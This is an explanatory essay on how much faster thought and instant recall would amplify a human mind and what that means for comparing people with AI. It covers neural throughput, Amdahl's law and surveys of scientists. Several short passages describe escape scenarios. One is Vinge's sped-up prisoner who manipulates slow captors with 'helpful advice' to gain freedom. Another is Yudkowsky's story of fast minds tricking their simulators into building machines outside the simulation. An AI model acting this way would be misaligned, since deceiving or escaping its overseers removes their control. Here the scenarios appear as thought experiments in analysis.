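# How much faster thought and direct access to information would amplify a human mind, and what this implies for comparing humans with AI

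## How fast does a human mind work, and how much can it take in?

Human thought is slow compared with electronics, and nobody can learn more than a tiny fraction of what other people have written down. In one thought experiment about intelligence, an ordinary person keeps their current memories, habits and talents, but their mind runs much faster than a brain does, and they can recall anything on record as easily as their own address. Some writers think this person would be vastly more capable. Others reply that speed is not intelligence, that so much information would overwhelm a mind, and that much of what is on record is wrong. AI systems already have versions of both advantages, so anyone who compares people with AI has to decide how to count them.

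As stated, the experiment changes speed and access, but people arguing about it often change quality of thought as well without saying so. The speedup is how many times faster than a normal human brain the mind runs, with its way of thinking unchanged. At a speedup of 1,000, a mind lives through 1,000 seconds of subjective time (time as that mind experiences it) for every second on the clock. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that does what a human mind can do but much faster. Direct access means having recorded information available in thought without reading, listening or searching for it. Quality of thought is how good a mind's ideas, concepts and judgements are for a given amount of thinking. The experiment assumes quality stays the same, though whether it would is a large part of the argument.

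At a speedup of 1,000, a problem that needs a year of nonstop thought would take about nine hours, if it requires only thought. Direct access to information would remove the years of study, the search for the right document and the forgetting afterwards. Neither change by itself would expand working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about.

Psychologists measure that store in chunks, a chunk being any group of items that earlier learning has bound into one. Chess masters recall whole positions because they see chunks that novices lack, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) notes. George Miller estimated the limit at seven chunks, give or take two, in 1956, and Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four in 2001. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026), which looks for bottlenecks in problem-solving, cites both. A sped-up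 person would still hold about four chunks at once but would replace them sooner. Direct access to information might not raise the limit either, if a recorded fact has to enter the same store before a person can reason with it.

### Neurons and transistors

Hopes for very large speedups come from comparing neurons with computer hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the figures from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less. Electronic processors can communicate optically at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, or 2.5 million times faster.

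Bostrom concludes that a brain has to be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres for a signal to travel between any two points in it and back within 10 milliseconds, whereas an electronic system could meet the same condition at the size of a dwarf planet. He also concludes that anything a brain does in under a second can involve no more than about a hundred sequential steps, perhaps only a few dozen. Brains therefore rely on parallel processing, with somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons working at the same time.

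The two numbers behind the ten million count different events, so their ratio is not a speedup. A neuron combines about a thousand incoming signals before it fires, and a processor cycle does far less than that. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) points out that the brain also has no central clock to compare with the processor's.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a blog post from when Nvidia's H100 was the newest machine-learning chip, illustrates the mistake with the older A100. The chip's clock ticks about once a nanosecond. Fetching a number from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks. Multiplying two matrices takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently. A typical language model (an AI system trained on a very large body of text to predict and produce text) chained some 200 of these multiplications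 to produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word. At 100 microseconds each, they took 20 milliseconds, so the model produced 50 tokens a second, which is not far from human reading speed. Each token took about twenty million clock ticks, which cancels the factor of ten million.

An engineer who works on AI chips objected in the comments that these delays come from economizing on hardware, not from physics. If every connection in the network had its own circuit, a model could run about a million times faster than a brain. For a model the size of GPT-3.5, that would take roughly 310,000 times the silicon of one H100. The post's author replied that light needs time to cross so much silicon, and the two did not settle the question. Arguments from these ratios to the powers of fast minds do sometimes apply a discount. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get* allows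 a thousand transistor operations for each neural operation, which would still leave a factor of ten thousand between a billion switchings a second and a hundred firings. That thousand is an assumed allowance, not a measurement. The ratio of switching speeds shows that physics permits speeds far above the brain's, but not how much of that extra speed a working mind could use.

When comparing humans with AI, it is better to time people than neurons. In the Model Human Processor, an old engineering model of a person using a machine, one cycle of perceiving and thinking takes about 110 milliseconds, which is about nine cycles a second. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) uses that value to give artificial game partners human-like delays.

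### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neurobiologists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that people use about 10 bits of information per second when perceiving, deciding or acting. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Zheng and Meister used almost a century of experiments, along with records of memory contests and video games, to calculate the throughput of each activity, which is the information a person demonstrably uses per second.

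The method is to ask how uncertain an observer would be about what the person does next. If the possible actions *a* have probabilities *p(a)*, the uncertainty is the entropy

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

Some of that variation has nothing to do with the task. A typist may strike a key after 91 milliseconds or after 92, and the text comes out the same. So Zheng and Meister subtract the entropy that remains once the context *C*, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far, is known:

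I = H(A) − H(A|C).

For a performance without errors the second term is zero, since anyone who knows the task can predict the actions.

An expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute types 2 words a second, or 10 keystrokes at 5 characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit on average, compared with the five or six bits it would carry if dozens of keys were equally likely. Typists rely on that predictability, and they slow down sharply when asked to copy random letters. The typist's rate is therefore 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. In an interview for The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister explained the figure another way. He said the typist could produce something like 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one of them takes about 10 bits.

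To test whether the fingers are the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister looked for feats in which people take information in first and act on it later. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. One record-holder took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of inspection. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the competitor absorbed 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, with hardly any movement. In speed cards, a champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, which gives 17.7 bits per second.

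Their full list is more uneven than the headline number.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Tetris, top players | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Rapid aiming movements in the laboratory | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
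| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising drawn objects | 30–50 |

The speech figure is higher partly because it measures the sounds of speech, including much of the redundancy that the typing figure excludes. Measured by words, speech carries about 13 bits per second, according to an estimate that *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites. The object figure depends on a modelling assumption. People who saw sixteen drawings for half a second mostly named two of them, and Zheng and Meister treat each name as a choice from a thousand nouns, or about 10 bits, which gives 20 bits in half a second.

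Reading is a stronger counterexample to the figure of 10 bits per second. The eye rests for 200 to 250 milliseconds on 7 to 9 letters at a time, which is 28 to 45 bits per second at the 1 bit per letter used for typing. People therefore read text three or four times as fast as they type it. Speed readers go faster but understand less. The figure of 10 bits per second is best read as an order of magnitude, covering values from about 5 to 50.

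Other measurements fall at or below the low end. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing with a mouse managed roughly 5 to 6 bits per second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* estimates the rate for the deliberate steering of thought alone at 3 to 4 bits per second.

The senses gather far more than this. One cone cell, the kind of light receptor used for daytime vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has some 6 million of them, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. At a throughput of 10 bits per second, a person uses about one bit for every hundred million the eye gathers. This ratio somewhat overstates the gap, because everyday scenes seldom bring the cones near their maximum and the retina compresses the signal at least tenfold before it enters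 the optic nerve, but a ratio of one to ten million would be just as strange.

Zheng and Meister call the gap unexplained, and they doubt that a shortage of neurons accounts for it. They can describe the form of the limit, though. The senses process thousands of signals in parallel, while deliberate thought handles one thing at a time. A guest at a party follows one conversation out of many, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one by one.

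The same rate limits how much a person can learn in a lifetime. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for a hundred years, or about 3.2 billion seconds, without ever sleeping, would end with about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister describe this as learning at the pace of a speed-cards champion, but the champion's actual 17.7 bits per second would give about 7 gigabytes. Either total would fit on a memory stick. Zheng and Meister estimate from the number of synapses that the brain's connections could in principle hold up to about 50,000 gigabytes. If that estimate is even roughly right, a lifetime is far too short to fill the brain's storage at either rate.

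### What the ten bits leave out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that standing, walking and recovering from a trip all depend on many unconscious signals, and told The New York Times (2024) that counting them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Sauerbrei did find the paper's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. In 2025, Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a comment in *Nature Neuroscience* titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". According to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, they argue that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think uses most of the nervous system's neurons and accounts for most of the information a person handles.

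In Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister grants that the survey covers mostly conscious activity, but adds that nobody has yet shown a case of someone learning or responding much faster than expected through unconscious processing. The paper's own argument is about learning. It argues that kittens raised among vertical stripes rewire their visual cortex but absorb only about 2 bits of information, because they learn only that edges lie within a range of 40 degrees rather than 180. This is a fair reply to the idea that people unconsciously absorb large amounts of information from experience, but it doesn't address Sauerbrei's point, which is about movement.

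The disagreement is mostly over what to count. Jiang (2026) returns to the Rubik's cube to explain this in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*. A skilled solver decides which face to turn a few times a second, and the measure counts those decisions. Gripping the cube, coordinating the muscles and correcting by touch are intricate, but they add nothing to the total because they carry out a decision already counted. Zheng and Meister's number holds under that definition, but it is far too low if the measure includes every signal the body needs to stay upright. The thought experiment is about deliberate thinking, for which both sides accept the number.

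Even for deliberate thinking, the figure measures usable output, not the computation behind it. Zheng and Meister give the example of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each answer carries about 10 bits, but the network uses 650,000 artificial neurons to extract them from an image of 1.2 million bits. Similarly, a chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then chooses among 32 legal moves has produced 5 bits, fewer than a typist produces in a second, but may have thought hard the whole time. The figure also doesn't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches behaviour. Jiang considers the size of any such stream an open empirical question, though Zheng and Meister are confident enough of the limit to predict that a brain implant would not raise it.

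If a mind with a throughput of 10 bits per second ran 1,000 times faster, it would process 10,000 bits per second of clock time but still 10 bits per second of subjective time. It would finish a shelf of books that takes an ordinary reader forty years in about two weeks, and would experience those two weeks as forty years.

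## What could a person do with a mind that ran thousands of times faster?

Writers who expect a great deal from faster thought are usually imagining speedups far above 1,000. Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer copy of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. In *On the potential of superfast minds*, Milan quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an emulation with a speedup of 10,000 would read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. With a speedup of a million, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

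The arithmetic roughly supports this. At 10,000 times normal speed, a four-hour afternoon holds 40,000 subjective hours, or about four and a half years, counting nights. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would take twenty years to work that many hours, so one thesis looks like a modest goal. At a million times normal speed, an eight-hour day holds about 900 years. Reading a 100,000-word book takes nearly seven hours at 250 words a minute, but would take 2.4 seconds at 10,000 times that speed if the pages could be turned fast enough.

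Bostrom also describes how slow the world would look, using the example of a friend dropping a teacup. The cup would fall one metre in just under half a second, which would feel like an hour and a quarter to a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's. Bostrom overestimates this as several hours, enough time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligent AI would end in disaster, reach the same figure of 10,000 on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book. They base it on transistor speeds, allowing a thousand transistor operations for each firing of a neuron. They consider this allowance very generous because it assumes the operations must happen one after another. The allowance doesn't include the computation that determines whether the neuron fires, but they would be surprised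 if that needed well over a thousand sequential steps.

They also argue that a strong advantage in only one or two respects may be decisive, as when the Spanish conquistadors turned fairly small advantages in technology and planning into dominance. But the conquistadors were also helped by local allies and European diseases, so their success is poor evidence for what faster thinking would achieve alone.

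### Half a billion years in three days

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* makes an extreme case for the power of speed, with humans as the fast thinkers. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. They stop after a month and a half and about 4.2 million bits, and the world's scientists have ten years to study the data before the next batch arrives. Each batch turns out to be one frame of a film showing a universe with five spatial dimensions. Physicists guess at that universe's laws of motion from the second frame, heavily revise their guess after the third, and predict the fifth almost exactly.

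Humanity concludes that the aliens who made the film are slow and not very bright, and are running our universe as a simulation. People work out the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the aliens' internet and solve the alien version of protein folding. Then they trick one alien into mixing some vials, which produces humanity's first machines outside the simulation. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity.

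Yudkowsky argues that a fast mind would receive very little new data per subjective year, but could learn far more from each piece than people normally do. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He accepts that one bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, but claims that human science falls far short of this limit.

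The upper limit is mathematically sound, but the story can't establish how much room there is below it. The story also strongly favours the fast side, which gets half a billion years in three days. That is a speedup of about 60 billion, some 6,000 times the ratio of transistor speed to neuron speed. The fast side is also an entire civilization with a thousand times our proportion of potential Einsteins, so much of its advantage comes from numbers and quality of thought rather than speed.

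### What speed is worth

Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* analyses the value of faster computation, starting from the point that nothing would change if everything sped up equally. Speeding up one thing means that more of it happens relative to other things, or that it happens before something it would otherwise have followed. More output in the same time is ordinary productivity. Finishing earlier can make a worthless result valuable. For example, a weather forecast is useful if it takes a few hours to calculate, but not if it takes years.

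Gains from speed often come all at once, when a process becomes fast enough to be useful. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shaking reaches them if detection, transmission and reaction together are fast enough. An airbag's control unit has to decide whether to deploy it within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Route planners became good enough for drivers when they could find a route in about a minute, and further speed was only a convenience. For a person whose mind ran 10,000 times faster, ten seconds' warning of an accident would give about 28 hours to think, but this would help only if something within reach could move in those ten seconds.

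Sandberg borrows Bostrom's principle that the value of a discovery is the benefit of having the answer sooner, which is usually less than the benefit of the answer itself. If a fast thinker finds a cure twenty years before anyone else would have, the discovery is worth twenty years of having the cure. On this account, fast minds should work on important problems that extra thought can solve but that would otherwise stay unsolved for a long time.

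Sandberg also warns that a faster decision isn't necessarily better, because it may be made before the facts are known. In financial trading, where a one-millisecond lead is worth, by one estimate, hundreds of millions of dollars or more, there is no time to double-check a signal. In 2013, for example, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur war of forty years earlier.

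### One fast mind and a thousand people

A research institute can get a thousand years of thinking in one year by hiring a thousand people. A single mind running 1,000 times faster would have the same number of hours, but it could use them differently.

Some work is easy to divide among people. One person needs 1,023 additions to add up 1,024 numbers. If 512 people each add a pair, then 256 of them add the results in pairs, and so on, the total is ready after ten rounds. Other work can't be split this way. Sandberg's example is calculating the motion of three bodies pulling on one another by gravity, where each step needs the result of the step before. The longest chain of steps that must be done in order is called the critical path, and adding helpers can't shorten it.

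Suppose a problem needs *T* steps of thought, with *C* of them on the critical path. A team of *n* people needs at least the time an ordinary person takes for *C* steps or *T/n* steps, whichever is longer. One person with a speedup of *n* needs only the time for *T/n* steps. Counting only thinking time, the fast person is never slower than the team, and is much faster when *C* is close to *T*. In the addition example, at one second per addition, the team takes ten seconds plus the time to pass the results around, while a mind with a speedup of 1,000 takes about one second.

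*Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists the need to communicate as another of the team's disadvantages. In its example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person running ten times faster finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. The post counts it as an advantage that the team's members know different things and approach a problem differently, but says a single fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

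That reply is only partly convincing. If study required only reading and thinking, a mind running 1,000 times faster could complete ten four-year degrees in about two weeks, but it would bring the same habits and blind spots to all ten. A thousand people start with different educations and don't share all their mistakes.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether more thinking produces more science. One had counted significant advances on four lists and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. This reader blamed organization, arguing that scientists cannot absorb most of what other scientists publish. Others thought that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first prize-winning measurements needed little more than a sample and a few wires. Some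 years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless layers and then destroying the surface they had been built on. One fast mind would avoid most of the organizational problem, but if the easy discoveries are gone, it would still face the same difficult experiments as everyone else.

### Experiments and other people stay slow

A person whose brain ran 10,000 times faster in an ordinary body would spend most of their time waiting. A nerve signal travelling at 120 metres a second takes about 17 milliseconds to go from head to hand and back. That would feel like nearly three minutes, not counting the time the muscles take to move. A ten-minute talk with a colleague would feel like 69 days.

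An emulation could avoid the limits of a physical body by living in a virtual world, but it would still have to wait for signals from distant places. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of the speed of light, so a question sent from London to New York and answered at once takes about 53 milliseconds. An emulation would experience that delay as about nine minutes at a speedup of 10,000, and almost fifteen hours at a million. Faster senses would not help much either. Sandberg notes that a sensor that samples more often collects less light or sound in each sample, until the signal is lost in noise.

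Science has the same problem with experiments. Suppose that thinking takes up a share *p* of the time a project needs, and that the rest goes on things thought can't hurry, such as growing cells, running machines and waiting for committees. If thinking becomes *s* times faster and nothing else changes, the project takes (1 − p) + p/s of its old time. Therefore

total speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

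Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If four years of a five-year project are spent thinking, *p* is 0.8. A speedup of 1,000 cuts those four years to a day and a half, but the project still takes a little over a year. A speedup of a million cuts them to two minutes, which saves only about another day and a half. Since 1/0.2 = 5, no speedup of thought can make this project more than five times faster.

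| Share of the project that is thinking | Total speedup if thought is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.98 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Pure mathematics is close to the bottom row, and most laboratory science is well above it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect the same pattern from AI. They argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and they expect larger gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology than in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. By the formula, faster thinking alone can produce a tenfold gain only if thinking is at least 90% of the work. Laboratory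 sciences could gain that much only if something else changed, such as the number of laboratories or the number of experiments each discovery needs.

Institutional schedules can also limit how quickly things get done. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US regulator's key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, which took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule that the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. They also suggest picturing a tenfold acceleration as a century of technological change at the normal pace, during which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

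### Could a fast thinker need fewer experiments?

The formula assumes that a faster thinker would run the same experiments as a slower one. But *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that, even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can design better experiments by comparing earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no single researcher could manage.

Better-chosen experiments could save a lot of time. Suppose an effect has a thousand possible explanations, all equally likely, and only one is right. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment could rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten would be enough. In the five-year project, that would cut the year of experiments to about a week. With thought running 1,000 times faster, the whole project would then go about 200 times faster instead of 5.

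Yudkowsky's ceiling applies here too. A yes-or-no result can't be expected to rule out more than half of the possibilities, so no amount of thinking could reduce the ten experiments to three unless each had more than two informative outcomes. Few real experiments divide the possibilities evenly. Needing fewer experiments also doesn't shorten any single one, and a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however well designed. How far a fast thinker could reduce the number of experiments therefore depends on how wasteful present ones are, which must differ greatly between fields.

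### A survey of 637 scientists

AI already gives scientists a mild version of this speedup, since it helps more with reading, coding and analysis than with laboratory work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 active scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day. The average saving was just under seven hours a week, which scientists mostly put back into research, but that average covers only those who reported a net saving (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). Someone who does forty hours' work in seven fewer hours is working about 1.2 times as fast.

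Even so, about 41% of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

The formula predicts a growing queue when only the thinking speeds up, but the survey is modest evidence for it. Hall points out that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and a quarter of them reported the opposite change. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team had not examined the quality of the hypotheses. Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering, but if they aren't, a longer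 list means only that ideas have become easier to produce.

Scientists also spend some of the time AI saves them checking its output. Of those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it this way, and 46% spend more than a quarter. How they check depends on the field. Anyone can test a mathematical proof against formal rules, but confirming a predicted protein function requires making the protein and testing it in a living system. Hall reports that AI has solved open problems in mathematics but has not sped up drug discovery to a comparable degree. Automated laboratories might narrow the difference, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

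In a survey for *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, most often on the grounds that it completes research tasks faster. They also studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. They caution that gains in some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

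When a laboratory has more ideas than it can test, someone has to choose among them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes choosing by how plausible an idea is, how much the test costs and how much uncertainty the result would remove. Simulations and calls to AI models also cost money, so the same choice comes up before any laboratory work. Codreanu described the difficult case to Gamble, in which one hypothesis is easy to test but would add little, while another is uncertain and expensive to test but might matter far more. A faster mind would have more time to weigh the two, but might still choose badly.

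## Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

Someone who weighs two hypotheses for a year of subjective time may choose better than someone who weighs them for an hour, or may make the same mistake after more thought. Writers on superintelligence have argued about this since at least 1993, often using the example of a dog's mind running at high speed.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the name "weak superhumanity" for what Bostrom later called speed superintelligence. "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, which he found hard to describe. He illustrated it by asking whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight if the dog's mind ran at very high speed.

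Weak superhumanity could still be dangerous. In the same passage, Vinge imagines a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. He argues that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the captors. Vinge also guesses that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks at that speed would feel like more than 57,000 years.

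### The fast-thinking dog

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh was responding to people who expect machine intelligence to rapidly outpace ours, partly because silicon is faster than the brain and keeps getting faster. Walsh also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems."

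Walsh accepts that faster hardware has helped AI, and in 2016 expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. Walsh argues only that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence, which in people also depends on years of experience and training. This objection only partly applies to a sped-up person, who could get through years of reading and mental practice quickly, but not years of dealing with patients, students or machinery.

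Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, objected that nobody has run the experiment. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he thinks a dog might learn to play a decent game of chess given thousands of years of training, since its brain is a neural network much like ours. He points to people who are missing most of their brain yet have nearly normal abilities, which suggests that brain structures are less specialized than they look. He also cites Intel's 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognize live speech but could do so if sped up.

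Neither comparison gives much support to the idea that extra speed would make a dog more intelligent. The people with missing brain tissue had human brains, so their recovery doesn't show what a dog's brain could do. A 286 processor with enough memory could have worked through a recording of the same speech and eventually produced the same words, so more speed only made the answer arrive in time to be useful. A dog would have to use its extra time to solve problems it can't solve now. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who has tried to define intelligence mathematically, remarks in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs differ from worms in more than speed.

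The dog is therefore a good reason to think that speed isn't enough for some minds. To apply to people, the argument also needs the premise that some insights are as far beyond human thinking as chess is beyond a dog's. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, think the possibility of whole brain emulation weakens Walsh's argument, presumably because an emulation would start with all of a person's abilities.

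### Can people understand everything that can be understood?

David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, rejects that extra premise. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the main passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In that passage, Deutsch responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack speed or memory, we can add it with computers, as people have for centuries with pencil and paper. He argues that if we lack something else, then part of the world can't be explained, a claim he considers equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural.

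The reply about speed and memory relies on a result from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. In *David Deutsch*, an episode of Patel's podcast, Deutsch argues that brains are universal in this sense, so their hardware limits only their speed and memory. Many problems of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, for instance, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve, and we fail at them because we run out of time, not because we lack some special faculty. On this view, any two minds above a certain threshold may differ in speed, memory and what they have learned, but neither can have an idea that the other could never understand.

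Deutsch puts dogs below the threshold. He says an animal inherits a program sophisticated enough to cope with places the animal has never seen. Patel raised the case of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle to open the door, which looks like a theory and an experiment. Deutsch thinks the program for jumping onto branches could produce the same behaviour. A dog caught in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, and a speedup of 1,000 would only make it shake 1,000 times faster, because it has no concept of making things worse for a moment in order to escape.

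The dog would need a different program. Deutsch told Patel that someone could in principle transfer the program of a human mind into an ape by making intricate changes to its neurons, though he thinks doing so would be highly immoral. Vinge suggested something similar in passing, that speeding up a dog's mind might have a different result if someone had cleverly rewired it first. So the dog example doesn't refute Deutsch, who expects a sped-up dog to fail for the same reason Vinge does.

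Differences between people are a harder test for Deutsch's view. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey. He said people at that level can't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said they could learn quantum computing if they first learned a great deal else about the culture it belongs to. In his opinion, what they know and want holds most of them back. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

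Patel countered that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested some unmeasured factor might be responsible, such as how adults treat a child around age four. That is possible, but he didn't say what the factor was, or why separate families would respond to it so consistently. If people do differ in more than speed, memory and knowledge, an ordinary person thinking much faster would not eventually think of everything Einstein did.

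Commenters in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* disputed the argument from universality. One objected that a truly universal computer has infinite memory, while a person's is finite, so some theories may not fit. Another replied that people can make more memory when they need it. A third said that computing something isn't the same as understanding it. With an endless notebook and endless time, this commenter could probably calculate a particular value of the Ackermann function, a number far too large to write out in practice, and still not understand the result.

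The last objection is the most serious, because working memory holds only about four chunks however fast a person thinks. Paper can store everything else, but a reader sees how the parts of a theory fit together only after compressing them into a few chunks. People can compress a lot through study, but universality doesn't guarantee that every true theory can be compressed enough.

Colin McGinn's 1989 philosophy paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* defends a view opposed to Deutsch's. It calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts can't extend to an understanding of that theory. A monkey may understand things that a rat can't, and humans may understand things that a monkey can't, such as the idea of an electron. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It would never arrive at the idea of an atom, though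 it might notice that something needed explaining. Running this mind faster would let it form more copies in the same time, but it still couldn't form the idea of an atom.

McGinn thinks people are in this position when they try to understand how the brain produces consciousness. One of McGinn's arguments is that a full theory of how a bat's brain produces its experience of echolocation would have to describe what the experience is like, and that nobody can form a concept of it without having experiences of that kind. McGinn holds that a natural explanation exists but that human minds can't reach it. Deutsch's reply to Rees doesn't address this possibility.

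McGinn's case also has a gap. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that his evidence, which is mostly our bafflement, shows only that we can't grasp the true theory intuitively, not that we can't produce it. Mathematicians, for example, reason correctly about ten-dimensional spaces that nobody can picture. A fast mind could gain a lot here, since it would have time to build and check a very long theory piece by piece, even if the whole never felt obvious.

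Neither side has a decisive test. Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could disprove his belief that all interesting problems are soluble, and McGinn concedes that the long failure to explain consciousness is suggestive but not conclusive. On either view, most unsolved problems in science and mathematics may be well within human reach, and faster thought could help solve them.

### Speeding up the thinker, the world or both

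Hutter asks what is speeding up. The analysis uses an agent, which receives observations and chooses actions, and an environment, which responds to those actions. Either can speed up without the other.

| What runs 1,000 times faster | Thinking time per observation | Observations per unit of subjective time | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and environment | Unchanged | Unchanged | None, seen from inside |
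| Agent only | 1,000 times more | 1,000 times fewer | Better reasoned, less informed |
| Environment only | 1,000 times less | 1,000 times more | Better informed, less reasoned |

If a mind and its world speed up together, nothing changes for that mind, as Sandberg also noted, and only an outside clock could reveal the difference. People in a simulated world would notice the speedup only if they could see our world, where everyone would seem to slow down. Hutter points out that we would look slower to them but not dumber.

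Now suppose only the agent speeds up. At a speedup of 1,000, a doctor whose patient has one blood test a day would have nearly three subjective years to think about each result. On any given date, the doctor would know as much about the patient as an ordinary doctor would, and would have thought about it far more. The doctor's decisions would be less informed only per unit of the doctor's own time. Someone who made one decision every subjective day would make 999 out of 1,000 without a new result. Hutter expects the extra reflection to improve decisions, but suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

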